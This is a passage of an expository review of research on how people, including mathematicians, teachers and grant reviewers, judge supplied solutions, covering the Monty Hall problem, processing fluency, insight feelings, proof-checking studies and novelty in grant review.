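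In *The Psychology of the Monty Hall Problem*, Krauss and Wang combined four aids in one version of the problem, including asking people to count cases instead of estimating probabilities and to look at the game from another perspective. According to Kemmann (2024), in *Replication of Study 1 by Krauss & Wang*, 38% of the 34 people who received this version in the original 2003 experiment correctly justified the right answer, compared with 3% of the 67 people in the control group. Even with all four aids, most people failed, but they had to find the solution themselves, while readers of vos Savant's column had already been given it.

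### What changed minds

Vos Savant asked mathematics teachers to have their classes play 400 rounds, 200 sticking and 200 switching. Switching should win about 133 of its 200 rounds if she was right, and about 100 if her critics were. Chance would seldom move either total by more than about 14, so a class could tell the two apart. Tierney reports that people tested the problem in classes at more than 1,000 schools, and that tens of thousands of students reached her conclusion. Hall's trial won four cars in ten rounds of sticking and eight in ten rounds of switching, which is much weaker evidence. Even if switching won only half the time, it would win eight or more cars in about one of every 18 sets of ten rounds.

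Playing the game repeatedly and counting wins works where counting cases may not, because nobody has to decide which cases are equally likely. It also resolves the ambiguity in the problem's wording, since whoever plays the host has to follow some rule.

The best-known person to reject the answer and later accept it is Paul Erdős, one of the most famous mathematicians of the twentieth century. Vazsonyi (1999), in *The Real-Life Adventures of a Decision Scientist*, describes telling him the puzzle and its answer when he visited in 1995. "No, that is impossible, it should make no difference," Erdős replied. Vazsonyi drew a decision tree, a branching diagram of the possible choices and outcomes, but Erdős would not accept it. An hour later he came back, irritated, and demanded to know the reason for switching. Vazsonyi could give no reason beyond the tree, so he ran a computer simulation of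 100,000 games. Erdős reluctantly accepted the answer but objected that he still did not understand why it was right. A few days later he telephoned to say that the mathematician Ron Graham had explained it and that he now understood.

In Vazsonyi's shorter account, *Erdos, Cars and Goats, and Bayes' Theorem*, the simulation convinces Erdős without the reluctance described in the longer one. Vazsonyi is the only witness for both versions, and neither records Graham's explanation, which he could not follow. The tree already included the host's rule, so ambiguous wording probably did not hold Erdős back. He was willing to think about the problem, but he wanted a reason he could follow, and the proof did not give him one.

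In *Which Door has the Cadillac?* (2003), Vazsonyi admits that he trusted the decision tree without any real insight into the problem. Similarly, in *Reasoning in the Monty Hall problem*, people who had played a card game with the same structure were more likely to switch but understood the probabilities no better.

Lee and Burns (2015), in *Convincing people of the Monty Hall Dilemma answer*, directly tested how people judge a supplied answer. They gave 120 psychology students who had got the puzzle wrong a two-sentence statement that switching wins in two of the three possible arrangements. One group had only the statement, another also had a diagram of the arrangements, and a third also played 50 simulated rounds. The students rated how convinced they were from 1 to 5, and Lee and Burns compared these ratings with scores on a numeracy test and on the Cognitive Reflection Test.

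| Solution supplied | Average conviction | Correlation with numeracy | Correlation with cognitive reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement only | 2.18 | −0.41 | −0.44 |
| Statement and diagram | 2.80 | −0.24 | 0.15 |
| Statement and 50 rounds | 3.33 | 0.10 | −0.24 |

Among students who were given only the statement, the more numerate were less convinced, as the letters to *Parade* might suggest. Each group had 40 students, so the size of that correlation is uncertain (roughly −0.64 to −0.11), and the other correlations with numeracy could be due to chance. But the link between numeracy and doubt was reliably weaker among the students who played the rounds.

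The result does not show that numerate people are worse judges. Lee and Burns supplied no wrong answers, so these students might have doubted a false statement just as much, and the two sentences they were given left them little to check. The students were not experts, and the experiment had no group of mathematicians. It also did not vary how much practice participants had in dividing the odds equally.

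## Ease of reading: when a solution feels right

Vos Savant's critics accepted a one-sentence argument that the chance of winning was 1/2 and rejected a full list of outcomes that gave 2/3. This may be because the argument for 1/2 was easier to follow. People sometimes treat the feeling that something is easy to read or understand, which psychologists call processing fluency, as a sign that it is true.

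A mental set could distort judging through fluency, the ease with which a person follows a solution. Practice with a method should make solutions that use it easier to follow. A judge who notices this ease but not its cause might take it as evidence that a solution is correct, and might take the effort of following an unfamiliar solution as evidence that it is wrong. Nobody seems to have tested this whole explanation by giving people practice with a method, measuring how easily they follow different solutions and asking them which are correct. It is inferred from experiments that each test only part of it.

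Practising a method also doesn't guarantee that it will feel easier than the alternative, because familiarity is only one source of ease. In the water-jar problems, the familiar solution takes three subtractions and the short one takes one, so even a practised person may find "23 − 3" easier to read. The students who judged solutions to the aircraft-fuel problem rated the common method as more complicated than the quick sum but still preferred it. Fluency should work against the mental set when the unfamiliar solution is simpler, and reinforce it when that solution is long or uses strange notation.

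### Dots that seem to add up

Reber, Brun and Mitterndorfer (2008), in *The use of heuristics in intuitive mathematical judgment*, tested whether people use symmetry as a sign that a sum is correct. Participants had to decide quickly whether additions made of dot patterns were correct. In two experiments, they accepted more additions with symmetric patterns than with asymmetric ones, whether or not the additions were correct.

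When the dots were symmetrical, people accepted more of both the correct and the incorrect additions, which suggests that symmetry biased them towards accepting. If it had only made the dots easier to count, they would have accepted more of the correct additions and fewer of the incorrect ones. Reber and colleagues relate the result to anecdotes about mathematicians who use beauty as a guide to truth, though judging dots quickly is very different from judging a proof.

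Symmetric arrays of dots also look less numerous than random ones, an illusion that Benedetto, Arrighi and Castaldi (2026) studied in *Late cortical dynamics mediate numerosity illusions induced by symmetry*. This illusion would not necessarily make a wrong addition look right. If symmetry made every pattern seem to have 10% fewer dots, the false sum 10 + 12 = 26 would look like 9 + 10.8 = 23.4, and the total would still be 18% too large. But if large patterns shrank more than small ones, an excessive total would look closer to correct, and part of the effect could come from misperceiving the numbers.

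Timing seems to matter too. In 2010 Sascha Topolinski and Rolf Reber reported an experiment that varied the delay between a problem and its solution by fractions of a second. People were more likely to judge a solution correct when it appeared sooner, even though a delay chosen by an experimenter is no evidence of a solution's merit. This task is closer to grading than the one with dot patterns, because people were judging supplied solutions to problems. Neither study varied how familiar the method was.

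### Solved anagrams and truer claims

A solution can also feel right because it arrives with a sudden sense of insight, often called an aha moment. In *The dark side of Eureka*, Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2020) tested with 300 people whether this feeling can make a claim seem true even when the insight is irrelevant to it. In an example given by Indiana Public Media (2023), people read "ithlium is the lightest of all metals," unscrambled the first word (lithium) and then rated how true the statement was. Solving the anagram made people more likely to call the statement true.

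The same group tested the idea again on a larger scale, using claims that nobody can prove. In *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2022) recruited two samples of 1,500 Americans. Some participants saw an unfinished claim, such as "Free will is a powerful ____", with the letters "oinliusl" below it. They had 15 seconds to find the word "illusion", then rated the completed claim from 1 (definitely false) to 12 (definitely true) and reported whether they had felt an aha moment. The others only rated the complete claims.

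| Comparison | Average rating | Average rating | Effect size (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sample | Anagram: 6.62 | No anagram: 5.75 | 0.46 |
| Second sample | Anagram: 6.81 | No anagram: 6.22 | 0.29 |
| First sample, solved anagrams only | Aha: 7.28 | No aha: 6.29 | 0.23 |
| Second sample, solved anagrams only | Aha: 7.29 | No aha: 6.45 | 0.23 |

The effects are small to moderate, and in the comparison between aha and no aha, the belief could produce the feeling. Someone who already thinks that free will is an illusion may find the missing word more readily and feel a stronger aha. Laukkonen and colleagues point out that the claims with the highest average ratings produced no more aha moments than those with the lowest, but this comparison across claims doesn't address differences between people.

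The comparison between groups has a different problem: the researchers excluded people who solved no anagrams or never felt an aha moment, which could only remove people from the group that had anagrams. They corrected this in a second experiment with 1,564 people, in which every group solved anagrams at some point. People who solved the anagram as part of the claim rated the claims 6.94 on average. Those who solved it first and then waited ten seconds for the claim gave an average of 5.98, about the same as people who rated each claim before solving anything.

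The people who waited ten seconds had also solved the anagram without the claim in front of them, so either the delay or the separation could explain the difference. The result therefore doesn't establish that the feeling wears off in ten seconds. The published numbers are also inconsistent, since the analysis covers 676 people but the four groups listed add up to 559.

Laukkonen and colleagues argue that fluency can't explain their results. People rated claims with a scrambled word as truer, even though they were harder to read, and among solved anagrams the aha moment still made a difference. If they are right, insight might sometimes help an unfamiliar solution. A grader who puzzles over a strange step and suddenly sees why it works could trust it more than a routine derivation.

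### How often the feeling is right

A sense of insight is usually connected to correctness, so there is some reason to trust it. In 2016 Carola Salvi and colleagues published four experiments in which students solved timed puzzles and reported whether each answer had come suddenly or through step-by-step analysis. In one of them, Scientific American reports, 38 people looked for a word that forms a compound with each of three others, as "apple" does with "crab", "pine" and "sauce". *Why Science Says You Should Trust Those Aha! Answers*, a magazine article, gives results for both verbal and visual puzzles. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving* reports a larger test, with about 430 people and three kinds of puzzle whose clues all point to one answer.

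| Puzzles | Insight answers correct | Analytic answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues, verbal | 94% | 78% |
| Salvi and colleagues, visual | 78% | 42% |
| Larger test, compound words | 63% | 38% |
| Larger test, TriBond | 38% | 19% |
| Larger test, LocBond | 63% | 34% |

Insight answers were more accurate on every kind of puzzle, but most of them were still wrong on the TriBond puzzles. An answer was about twice as likely to be correct when it came with a feeling of insight. That feeling can therefore help someone choose between two guesses, though it is a poor reason to stop checking.

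Guessing may explain part of the gap. *Normative Data for 84 UK English Rebus Puzzles* describes Salvi's explanation that people who analyse a problem can stop early and offer a partial result when time is running out, while people either have an insight or don't. Drexel University's *Trust Your Aha! Moments, Experiments Show They’re Probably Right* says that people who had more insights tended to miss the deadline instead of giving a wrong answer. But the gap remained when the researchers removed answers given instantly or just before the deadline.

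The solvers produced all of these answers themselves. A feeling of insight may be better evidence that an answer is right when it follows work on the problem than when it comes from reading a finished answer, because the feeling could reflect that work. Laukkonen, Schooler and Tangen (2018) describe an experiment in which people saw the solution to an anagram too briefly to notice it, then reported more insights without knowing what had helped them. The feeling can therefore reflect relevant information that the person may be unable to identify.

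Showing people the solution also changes how they rate their aha experience. *"Aha!" is stronger when preceded by a "huh?"* (2019) compared ratings from before and after people saw the answer, and found that the effect of seeing it depended on whether they had solved the problem correctly. Researchers therefore can't assume that the feeling tracks correctness as well when people grade a supplied solution as when they produce their own.

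An unfamiliar method gives a more specific reason to doubt the feeling. In their 2022 paper, Laukkonen and colleagues suggest that an idea feels true because it fits what a person has already learned. That makes the feeling valuable to an expert working on ordinary problems. But a correct solution that departs from everything the expert has practised may fit badly and so not feel true. This may have happened to Erdős, who accepted the simulation of the Monty Hall problem but complained that he still didn't see why switching worked.

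### Once the answer is visible, the problem looks easy

Seeing an answer can also distort a judgment about the problem itself. In 1996, Colleen Kelley and Larry Jacoby asked people to predict how hard anagrams would be for others. According to Koriat and Bjork's summary in *Illusions of Competence in Monitoring One's Knowledge During Study* (2005), people who had first solved an anagram themselves predicted its difficulty quite well, while those who could see the solution when predicting were much less accurate. The chess experts who overestimated how many players would find the shorter mate had also seen the answer before making their predictions.

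People who solve an anagram can judge its difficulty by how much they struggled, which people who only read the solution can't do. Koriat and Bjork also describe a 1990 experiment in which people tapped out the rhythm of a well-known song and predicted whether a listener would recognise it. The tappers expected listeners to succeed about 50% of the time, but they succeeded less than 3% of the time. The tappers knew the song and could not set that knowledge aside.

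Koriat and Bjork explain such errors by distinguishing how readily a question brings an answer to mind from how well the two seem to fit when seen together. When people hear "find" and say the first word they think of, only 2.5% say "seek", because words such as "lose" compete with it. But when people see both "find" and "seek", the competing words no longer matter and the two look closely related.

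To test this, Koriat and Bjork had 24 students study 60 pairs of words and estimate the chance that they would recall the second word when shown the first. The students overestimated their recall for unrelated pairs and underestimated it for strongly associated ones. Koriat and Bjork had also expected overconfidence for weakly associated pairs but found no reliable sign of it, so a visible answer doesn't make every pair look easier to recall than it is.

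The same distinction may explain why strong chess players missed the shorter mate while experts who had been shown it thought it easy. It also suggests that a grader may recognize a clever solution as correct but give it little credit because it looks like something anyone would have thought of.

Experience does not always correct these impressions. The Psychologist, a British magazine, describes research by Topolinski and colleagues in which people expected anagrams to be easier to solve when the jumbled letters were easy to pronounce. Such anagrams are in fact harder, and even people with a lot of anagram experience made this mistake.

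### Whether hard reading makes people check

If easy reading encourages people to accept an answer without checking it, making the text harder to read might encourage them to check. In 2007 Adam Alter and colleagues gave 40 Princeton students the Cognitive Reflection Test. Half read it in a clear font and half in small, grey italics. Those who read the clear font averaged 1.90 correct answers out of three, and those who read the italics averaged 2.45. The result appeared in several bestselling books.

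The finding that hard-to-read fonts help people solve problems has not held up. In *Disfluent Fonts Don’t Help People Solve Math Problems*, Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015) combined the original experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, covering 7,367 people in total. The average score was 1.43 with a normal font and 1.42 with a hard-to-read one. The 95% interval for the effect of the hard-to-read font ran from 0.06 fewer correct answers to 0.05 more, which rules out an effect of the original size.

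The original difference came entirely from one question, about how long 100 machines take to make 100 widgets. Sixteen of the 20 students who read it in the hard-to-read font solved it, compared with four of the 20 who read it in the clear font. Half of a sample of 300 other Princeton students solved it, so the clear-font group probably did unusually badly by chance. The hard-to-read font did not help on the bat-and-ball problem, even in the original experiment.

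Perhaps a hard-to-read font helps only people who can solve the problem once they stop to think. Meyer and colleagues looked for this among people with high scores on an intelligence test and among those who could solve all three problems after a hint, and found no benefit in either group. Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2020), in *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems*, likewise found no benefit at any level of numeracy. In the experiments that measured time, people took an average of 53 seconds with the hard-to-read font instead of 50, but they may have spent the extra seconds making out the words.

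Those experiments asked people to find answers. There is less evidence on judging supplied arguments, and it is no more encouraging. Alter and colleagues also reported that a hard-to-read font reduced belief bias on syllogisms, but Meyer and colleagues count one successful replication of that result and four failures.

Another test asks, "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Many people answer "two" without noticing that the story is about Noah. The question resembles grading because the error is in material someone else supplied. An early report that people notice the error more often when the font is hard to read also failed to replicate. Beucler (2025) had people answer such questions under time pressure while doing another task, then answer again with no time limit. Some people noticed the error even when rushed. Those who missed it were still less confident, as if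 they had half detected it. Both results varied with how closely the wrong name was related to the right one.

A familiar derivation with one altered step can mislead graders in a similar way, because the wrong step looks much like the one they expect. If graders also lose some confidence when they miss an error, asking them how sure they are might identify solutions that need a second look. Making the solutions harder to read, such as by printing them in grey italics, probably would not help graders catch errors.

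### An expert with an hour and a pencil

People who judge a dot pattern at a glance have no time to count, so they must rely on an impression. An expert with an hour can check a solution decisively, for example by counting the dots or multiplying out the brackets. Speeded experiments are therefore weak evidence of the expert's final verdict on a solution checked this way.

Fluency can still influence people who have time to read properly. *Towards a better understanding of the legibility bias in performance assessments* (Greifeneder, Zelt and colleagues, 2012) describes a systematic bias in favour of legible handwriting. An earlier paper, *On Writing Legibly* (abstract reprinted in the blog post *Was mom right?*), reports three experiments in which readers rated essays higher when the handwriting was legible, and links this to how fluently they could read it. *Presentation-mode effects in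 large-scale writing assessments* (2020) found that raters scored typed transcripts higher than the handwritten originals, even on the quality of the content.

Graders can at least partly resist the bias, as the experiments in *On Writing Legibly* showed. In *The effect of variations in handwriting and print on evaluation*, 53 teachers marked compositions that impartial experts had all graded at 80%. The teachers let features of the presentation affect their marks when they considered this fair and overlooked features they thought irrelevant. But there is no decisive way to check the quality of an essay, so these results apply more readily to a chess plan or a research proposal than to a piece of algebra.

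Even in algebra, an expert may not be able to check every step of a long derivation in an hour. The expert could then skip the familiar steps because they are easy to read, and so miss an error. The same danger arises when an AI system writes a wrong answer in smooth, conventional prose.

Beucler's procedure could show how much of a first impression lasts. Experts would judge correct and wrong solutions that use familiar and unfamiliar methods, first after ten seconds and again after an hour of working on paper. If they accepted too many familiar solutions and rejected too many unfamiliar ones at first, but corrected both errors later, fluency would mainly affect graders who work quickly. If they still accepted wrong familiar solutions after an hour, their written work would show whether they had checked the faulty step.

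## Mathematicians, teachers and grant reviewers judging unfamiliar work

A mathematician can check most short proofs step by step within an hour. Mathematicians do this when they referee papers or mark students' work, and researchers have observed some of them doing it. Most of the proofs in these studies used ordinary methods, so the studies show more about how mathematicians check proofs than about how they treat unfamiliar ones.

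### Agreement on wrong proofs, disagreement on right ones

Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, asked eight research mathematicians to think aloud as they decided whether up to eight arguments were valid proofs. All the arguments came from number theory, and none of the mathematicians specialised in it. Weber told them that students had written the first four arguments and that the rest were the kind a mathematician might submit to a journal. Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, reused five of the arguments, added a new one and recorded the eye movements of 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates as they read.

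The four student arguments are attempted proofs that if n² is divisible by 3, then so is n. The table shows how many people accepted each one.

| Argument | Weber's mathematicians | Inglis and Alcock's mathematicians | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student proof by cases, with several errors | 0 of 8 | 0 of 12 | 9 of 18 |
| Student proof by contradiction, awkwardly written | 7 of 8 | 7 of 12 | 11 of 18 |
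| Student proof with a missing step | 2 of 8 | 5 of 12 | 4 of 18 |
| Student proof that assumes its conclusion | 0 of 8 | 0 of 12 | 11 of 18 |
| Infinitely many primes of a certain form, with one false step | 0 of 8 | 0 of 12 | 8 of 18 |
| Integral of 1/x, found by taking a limit | – | 6 of 12 | 11 of 18 |

No mathematician accepted any of the three arguments with a clear error, while the undergraduates accepted them about half the time.

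The argument about primes is the best test of whether familiarity hides an error. Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes by supposing that a list of them was complete, multiplying them all together and adding 1 to get a number that no prime on the list divides. The flawed argument does much the same with primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, such as 5 and 13, except that it adds 4. It then relies on the false claim that every number with a remainder of 1 has a prime factor with a remainder of 1. For example, 9 has a remainder of 1, but its only prime factor is 3. The claim is true for a remainder of 3, and textbooks use that version to prove a similar theorem.

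The argument had a familiar form, a true conclusion and one bad step. None of the 20 mathematicians accepted it, although some should have if they scrutinised only what they doubted.

The mathematicians disagreed more about sound work. The proof by contradiction is valid because if n is not a multiple of 3, it must be 3k + 1 or 3k + 2, and the square of either leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3. But five of Inglis and Alcock's 12 mathematicians rejected it. One complained that the student had most of the ingredients but put them in the wrong order and didn't explain them. Proof by contradiction is a standard method, so unclear writing is a more likely cause of these rejections than an unfamiliar approach.

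If we count this proof as correct and the three flawed arguments as wrong, Inglis and Alcock's mathematicians accepted the correct proof 58% of the time and never accepted a wrong argument. Counting zero acceptances as half of one, so that d′ can be calculated, gives a d′ of about 2.4 and a c of about 1.0. The undergraduates accepted the correct proof 61% of the time and wrong arguments 52% of the time, for a d′ of about 0.2 and a c of about −0.2. The mathematicians therefore look like strict judges who can tell right from wrong, while the undergraduates were close to guessing. But the figure for correct work depends on a single badly written proof, and mathematicians would surely accept clearly written proofs more often.

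The argument about the integral of 1/x comes closest to an unfamiliar method for a familiar result. The usual rule for integrating xᵏ fails when k is −1, because it would mean dividing by zero. The argument writes the rule as

∫ xᵏ dx = (xᵏ⁺¹ − 1)/(k + 1) + c

and lets k approach −1. The fraction then approaches ln x, the natural logarithm, which is the right answer. When x is 2 and k is −0.99, for example, the fraction is 0.6956, and ln 2 is 0.6931.

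The mathematicians split evenly on this argument. One objected that people usually define the logarithm as this integral and then use it to define the exponential function. She guessed that the reverse order would work, but she could not tell which definitions the argument was using. A mental set could produce this objection, since she was comparing the argument with the order she was used to. But the objection is also reasonable, because a proof that relied on a circular definition would prove nothing. The argument also assumes without proof that the limit of the integrals is the integral of the limit. A mathematician could have rejected it for its unusual method or for its missing justification, and the study cannot separate the two.

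Inglis and Alcock suggest that the mathematicians may have disagreed because some missed problems that others saw, or because they had different standards for what a proof can leave out. A larger 2013 study by Inglis, Mejía-Ramos, Weber and Alcock favours the second explanation. Davies, Miller and Infante (2021) summarise that study in *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof*. They report that mathematicians again disagreed about whether several proofs were valid, and that applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept an argument. Training in a field may therefore affect how strict a judge is. This does not show that the judges preferred their own field's methods, because a general tendency to accept arguments would produce the same result.

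In 2026, experts grading proofs written by AI systems also had trouble distinguishing incomplete proofs from wrong ones. They passed any proof whose flaws were minor and probably easy to fix, but some answers were borderline, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

Letting judges say they are unsure may prevent some false rejections. Weber's mathematicians could decline to give a verdict. In 13 readings of the three valid journal-style proofs, they accepted the proof eight times, withheld a firm verdict five times and never rejected it. Inglis and Alcock made people choose between valid and invalid before asking how certain they were, so people who only had doubts about a proof may have been counted as rejecting it.

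### Checking one line at a time

A reader checking a proof line by line asks what justifies each statement, given the statements before it. Authors often leave the justification out, so the reader has to notice that the step needs one, work out what it is and decide whether it holds.

One of Weber's proofs, for instance, assumes that n leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 and then states that n is not a perfect square. One mathematician wasn't sure about this, so he squared a general odd number: (2k + 1)² = 4(k² + k) + 1. This showed him that an odd square leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, so he accepted the step.

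Checking whether each step follows could protect a judge from preferring familiar methods, because a judge can verify a step they would never have thought of. For example, the remainder of 4(k² + k) + 1 does not depend on how the judge would have approached the problem. A judge who asks whether the whole argument seems plausible lacks this protection, because that impression depends on what has worked before.

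The eye movements suggest that mathematicians do read this way. They moved their eyes between lines about 79 times per proof, compared with 53 for the undergraduates, and most of the extra movements were between neighbouring lines. On the argument about primes, Inglis and Alcock counted how often readers looked back to the previous line and then returned. Mathematicians did this 14.9 more times for steps that needed a justification than for steps that did not, while undergraduates did it 5.0 more times. The undergraduates also spent a larger share of their time on formulae (55% against 45%), and so less on the words that usually express the logic.

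If mathematicians skimmed a proof before checking it, an unfamiliar approach could put them off early. Several of Weber's participants said they begin with an overview, but Inglis and Alcock found that, on average, half of the mathematicians' reading time had passed before they first looked at the last line. One mathematician said afterwards that she usually scans a proof before reading it closely, but her eye movements showed that she had not done so. Although these proofs were short, *Watching mathematicians read mathematics* reports no evidence of skimming with research papers either. In *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018) found negligible differences between people reading to check a proof and people reading to understand it.

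Mathematicians can still form an impression of a proof's structure from its first few lines. Seven of the eight mathematicians in Weber's study identified the method of proof, such as contradiction, before they checked individual steps. One rejected an argument as soon as he saw that its second line assumed the conclusion.

They also don't prove every step to themselves. Weber counted 225 occasions on which a mathematician read a statement that needed judging.

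| Response to the statement | Occasions |
|---|---|
| Accepted at once, without comment | 122 |
| Accepted after constructing a short proof | 15 |
| Accepted after an informal argument | 33 |
| Accepted after trying examples | 19 |
| Accepted for some other reason | 10 |
| Rejected | 20 |
| Left undecided | 6 |

In more than half of these cases, the mathematician relied on experience to see that the step was right. A mental set could influence those judgments, although immediate acceptance is more likely to lead someone to miss a familiar error than to reject a correct but unfamiliar step.

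Comments in the interviews are consistent with this. A specialist in analysis said they could trust their intuition about whether an argument flowed correctly in their own field, but had to check every step in number theory because they did not trust their intuition there. If other experts behave like this, they read unfamiliar work more carefully. Another mathematician said he would probably just believe a published proof in a field he didn't know. Neither described rejecting a proof because its method was new to them, though the remark about scanning shows that mathematicians can be wrong about their own habits.

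### When the author is a student

Line-by-line checking protects an unusual proof only if the judge keeps reading after reaching something odd. Six of Weber's eight mathematicians said they would check a student's proof differently from a colleague's, and four said they were more inclined to assume that a doubtful step was wrong if a student had written it. One said he usually takes anything strange in a student's proof to be nonsense but tries harder to understand a colleague. He said he would never finish grading if he gave every student the same benefit of the doubt.

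Experts could plausibly reject correct work this way, even though they could have verified it. Assuming that a strange step is a mistake makes some sense, because most strange steps in students' proofs probably are mistakes and the assumption saves time for a marker with a large pile of scripts. But it disadvantages the few students whose strange step is correct.

Davies and colleagues tested the effect of authorship by showing nine mathematicians the same proofs twice, first as a colleague's lecture material and then as a student's work. One proof shows that there are 100 consecutive whole numbers with no prime among them. It starts from 101!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 101. Then 101! + 2 is divisible by 2, 101! + 3 is divisible by 3, and so on up to 101! + 101. The researchers had left some details out of each proof. Most mathematicians accepted a proof when they thought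 a colleague had written it and became more critical when they thought it was a student's.

The mathematicians always judged the proof as a colleague's first, and they gave it a mark out of ten only when judging it as a student's. Some of the extra criticism of the student's version could therefore come from reading the proof a second time or from having to mark it. The proofs were also incomplete rather than unusual. A colleague who skips a detail can almost certainly supply it, but a student may not know that it is needed. One mathematician said that she would accept a shortened proof from a student in an advanced course but would be less convinced by it in an introductory one.

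Markers also consider what a proof reveals about the student. In *Mathematics Professors’ Evaluation of Students’ Proofs* (2016), four mathematicians gave each of six student proofs a mark out of ten. Davies and colleagues report that these professors often referred to the students' understanding as well as to the text. A low score may therefore mean that the marker thinks the student was confused, even if every line is true.

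### Methods that divide mathematicians

Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, varied the method more directly. They asked 94 mathematicians whether five arguments counted as proofs. Three used standard methods, one relied on a picture and one on a computer. There was a strong consensus that the standard arguments were valid, but the mathematicians disagreed about the other two.

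The unusual methods were therefore the ones that some mathematicians refused to accept. However, they may have understood both arguments and disagreed about what a proof is. A picture can mislead by showing only a special case, and a person can't check a long computation by hand. The participants knew that many other mathematicians might not share their verdict, so they did not simply find the unfamiliar arguments wrong. The study also lacked an equally unusual argument that everyone agreed was faulty, so it can't show whether participants were worse at telling good unusual arguments from bad ones or just stricter about accepting them.

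In *Mathematicians’ assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*, Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues (2021) asked 38 mathematicians which proofs of one proposition explained it best, and found extremely high agreement. The mathematicians would probably have agreed less if each had favoured the methods of their own speciality, but they could still share a preference for methods that everyone learns as a student. The study also asked about explanation rather than validity, and a valid proof can explain little. Erdős, for example, was persuaded about the Monty Hall problem by a simulation that he thought explained little.

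### Teachers and the methods they teach

A pupil might work out 52 − 38 by subtracting 8 from 2 to get −6, subtracting 30 from 50 to get 20, and adding these to get 14. This method always works, but many schools teach pupils to borrow a ten instead. A teacher could mark the solution wrong because of a mental set, seeing −6 where the borrowed ten should be and reading no further. A teacher with weak subject knowledge might follow the working but not know whether the method works for other numbers. Another might know that the method is valid but still give no credit because the test was on borrowing.

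The pupil gets the same mark in each case, so a researcher cannot find the cause by counting rejected solutions. The researcher could instead ask teachers separately whether the answer is right, whether the method always works and what mark it deserves. The researcher should also show them an unusual method that is wrong, such as taking the smaller digit from the larger in each column, which gives 26.

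Research on how teachers judge proofs offers some evidence of a preference for familiar forms. Weber describes a 1989 study by Martin and Harel in which trainee elementary teachers accepted flawed arguments in the traditional two-column format but rejected valid proofs written in paragraphs. Familiarity would explain both errors. But the trainees were responding to the proofs' layout rather than their method, and the underlying cause could be weak subject knowledge, since someone who can't follow an argument has little to go on except its appearance.

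Even well-qualified teachers find this hard. Weber also cites Knuth's 2002 interviews with 16 high-school teachers, many of whom would accept flawed arguments as proofs. We would expect teachers who insist on their own method to reject too many arguments, not accept too many. The teachers' mistakes look more like the low sensitivity of the undergraduates in the eye-movement study, who accepted wrong proofs almost as often as the correct one. Neither study measured how often teachers reject a pupil's correct but unconventional solution.

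The evidence that markers apply rules about what a course has taught is better, although it comes from mathematicians marking supposed student work. The student proof with a missing step goes straight from n × n = 3x to the conclusion that 3 divides n. A standard theorem fills the gap: if a prime divides a product, it divides at least one of the factors. All eight of Weber's mathematicians noticed this, yet five rejected the proof, two accepted it and one said he could not judge it without knowing what the student had been taught. One who rejected it reasoned that the class could not have covered the theorem yet, because the exercise would then be pointless.

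These mathematicians knew the step was true, so neither a mental set nor ignorance explains the rejections. They were judging whether the student was entitled to use the theorem. Anyone who hires experts to grade solutions can avoid this ambiguity by telling them whether to grade for correctness or for use of an approved method.

### Grant proposals assigned at random

Reviewers of research proposals have no decisive way to check a proposal, because nobody knows how the research will turn out. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran a real grant competition at an American medical school to see how reviewers respond to proposals close to or far from their own expertise. They received 150 proposals on hormone-related diseases and recruited 142 accomplished researchers to review them. Each reviewer scored 15 randomly assigned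 proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact, giving 2,130 scores. Reviewers did not know who wrote the proposals, so the author's reputation should have had little influence.

A professional librarian labelled each proposal with terms from the standard index of medical research. Boudreau and colleagues compared these with the terms attached to each reviewer's own publications to measure how close the reviewer was to the topic. They measured novelty as the share of all pairs of terms in a proposal that had never appeared together in the published literature. A proposal with 12 terms, for example, has 66 pairs.

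Reviewers were harsher on work close to their own. After adjusting for each proposal's average score and each reviewer's general leniency, reviewers whose work was most distant from a proposal scored it 0.86 points higher than those whose work was closest (95% interval about 0.2 to 1.5). Random assignment makes it likely that distance caused the difference. Ranking the proposals by their closest reviewers' scores alone would have moved them by more than 30 places on average.

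If experts simply favoured what they knew, we would expect the opposite. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that specialists see more in a proposal, and that much of what they notice is faults an outsider would miss. They consider rivalry a less likely explanation. They argue that a reviewer's private interests, whatever they were, should shift responses to close proposals and to conventional ones in the same direction, but the responses did not follow that pattern.

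By contrast, more novel proposals received higher scores up to a point, but the most novel fifth did worse. A straight line fitted to the whole range drops 2.67 points from the least novel proposal to the most novel (95% interval about 1.4 to 3.9), but it describes this pattern poorly. The analysis used only 689 scores, from proposals submitted within the university. At about 14 reviewers per proposal, those scores cover only about 50 proposals.

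The researchers could assign reviewers at random but could not vary a proposal's novelty, so they adjusted for its topic, length, references and figures, and for its author's publication record. They argue that little else could account for the result, and suggest that reviewers misunderstand ideas outside the established approach. But they concede that they can't rule out that highly novel proposals really do have worse prospects on average.

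A riskier proposal can be the better one. Suppose one project has an 80% chance of producing a benefit of 5 and another has a 5% chance of producing a benefit of 100. The expected benefits are 4 and 5, so a funder that supports many projects should prefer the second, even though it will probably fail. A reviewer who marks it down for risk is applying a standard that the funder may not share. But if novel projects also have lower expected benefits, the low scores are correct.

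Boudreau and colleagues had reviewers' scores but no measure of a proposal's true quality, so they couldn't count false rejections or tell whether reviewers undervalue novelty. A funder could learn more by supporting some novel and some conventional proposals that received the same scores. If reviewers undervalue novelty, the novel projects should turn out better on average.

The novelty measure also can't distinguish an unfamiliar method from a confused idea. A proposal scores as highly novel if it combines subjects that nobody has combined before, though there may be a good reason nobody has. The indexing terms cover topics as well as methods, so a conventional technique applied to an unusual pair of subjects can also count as novel.

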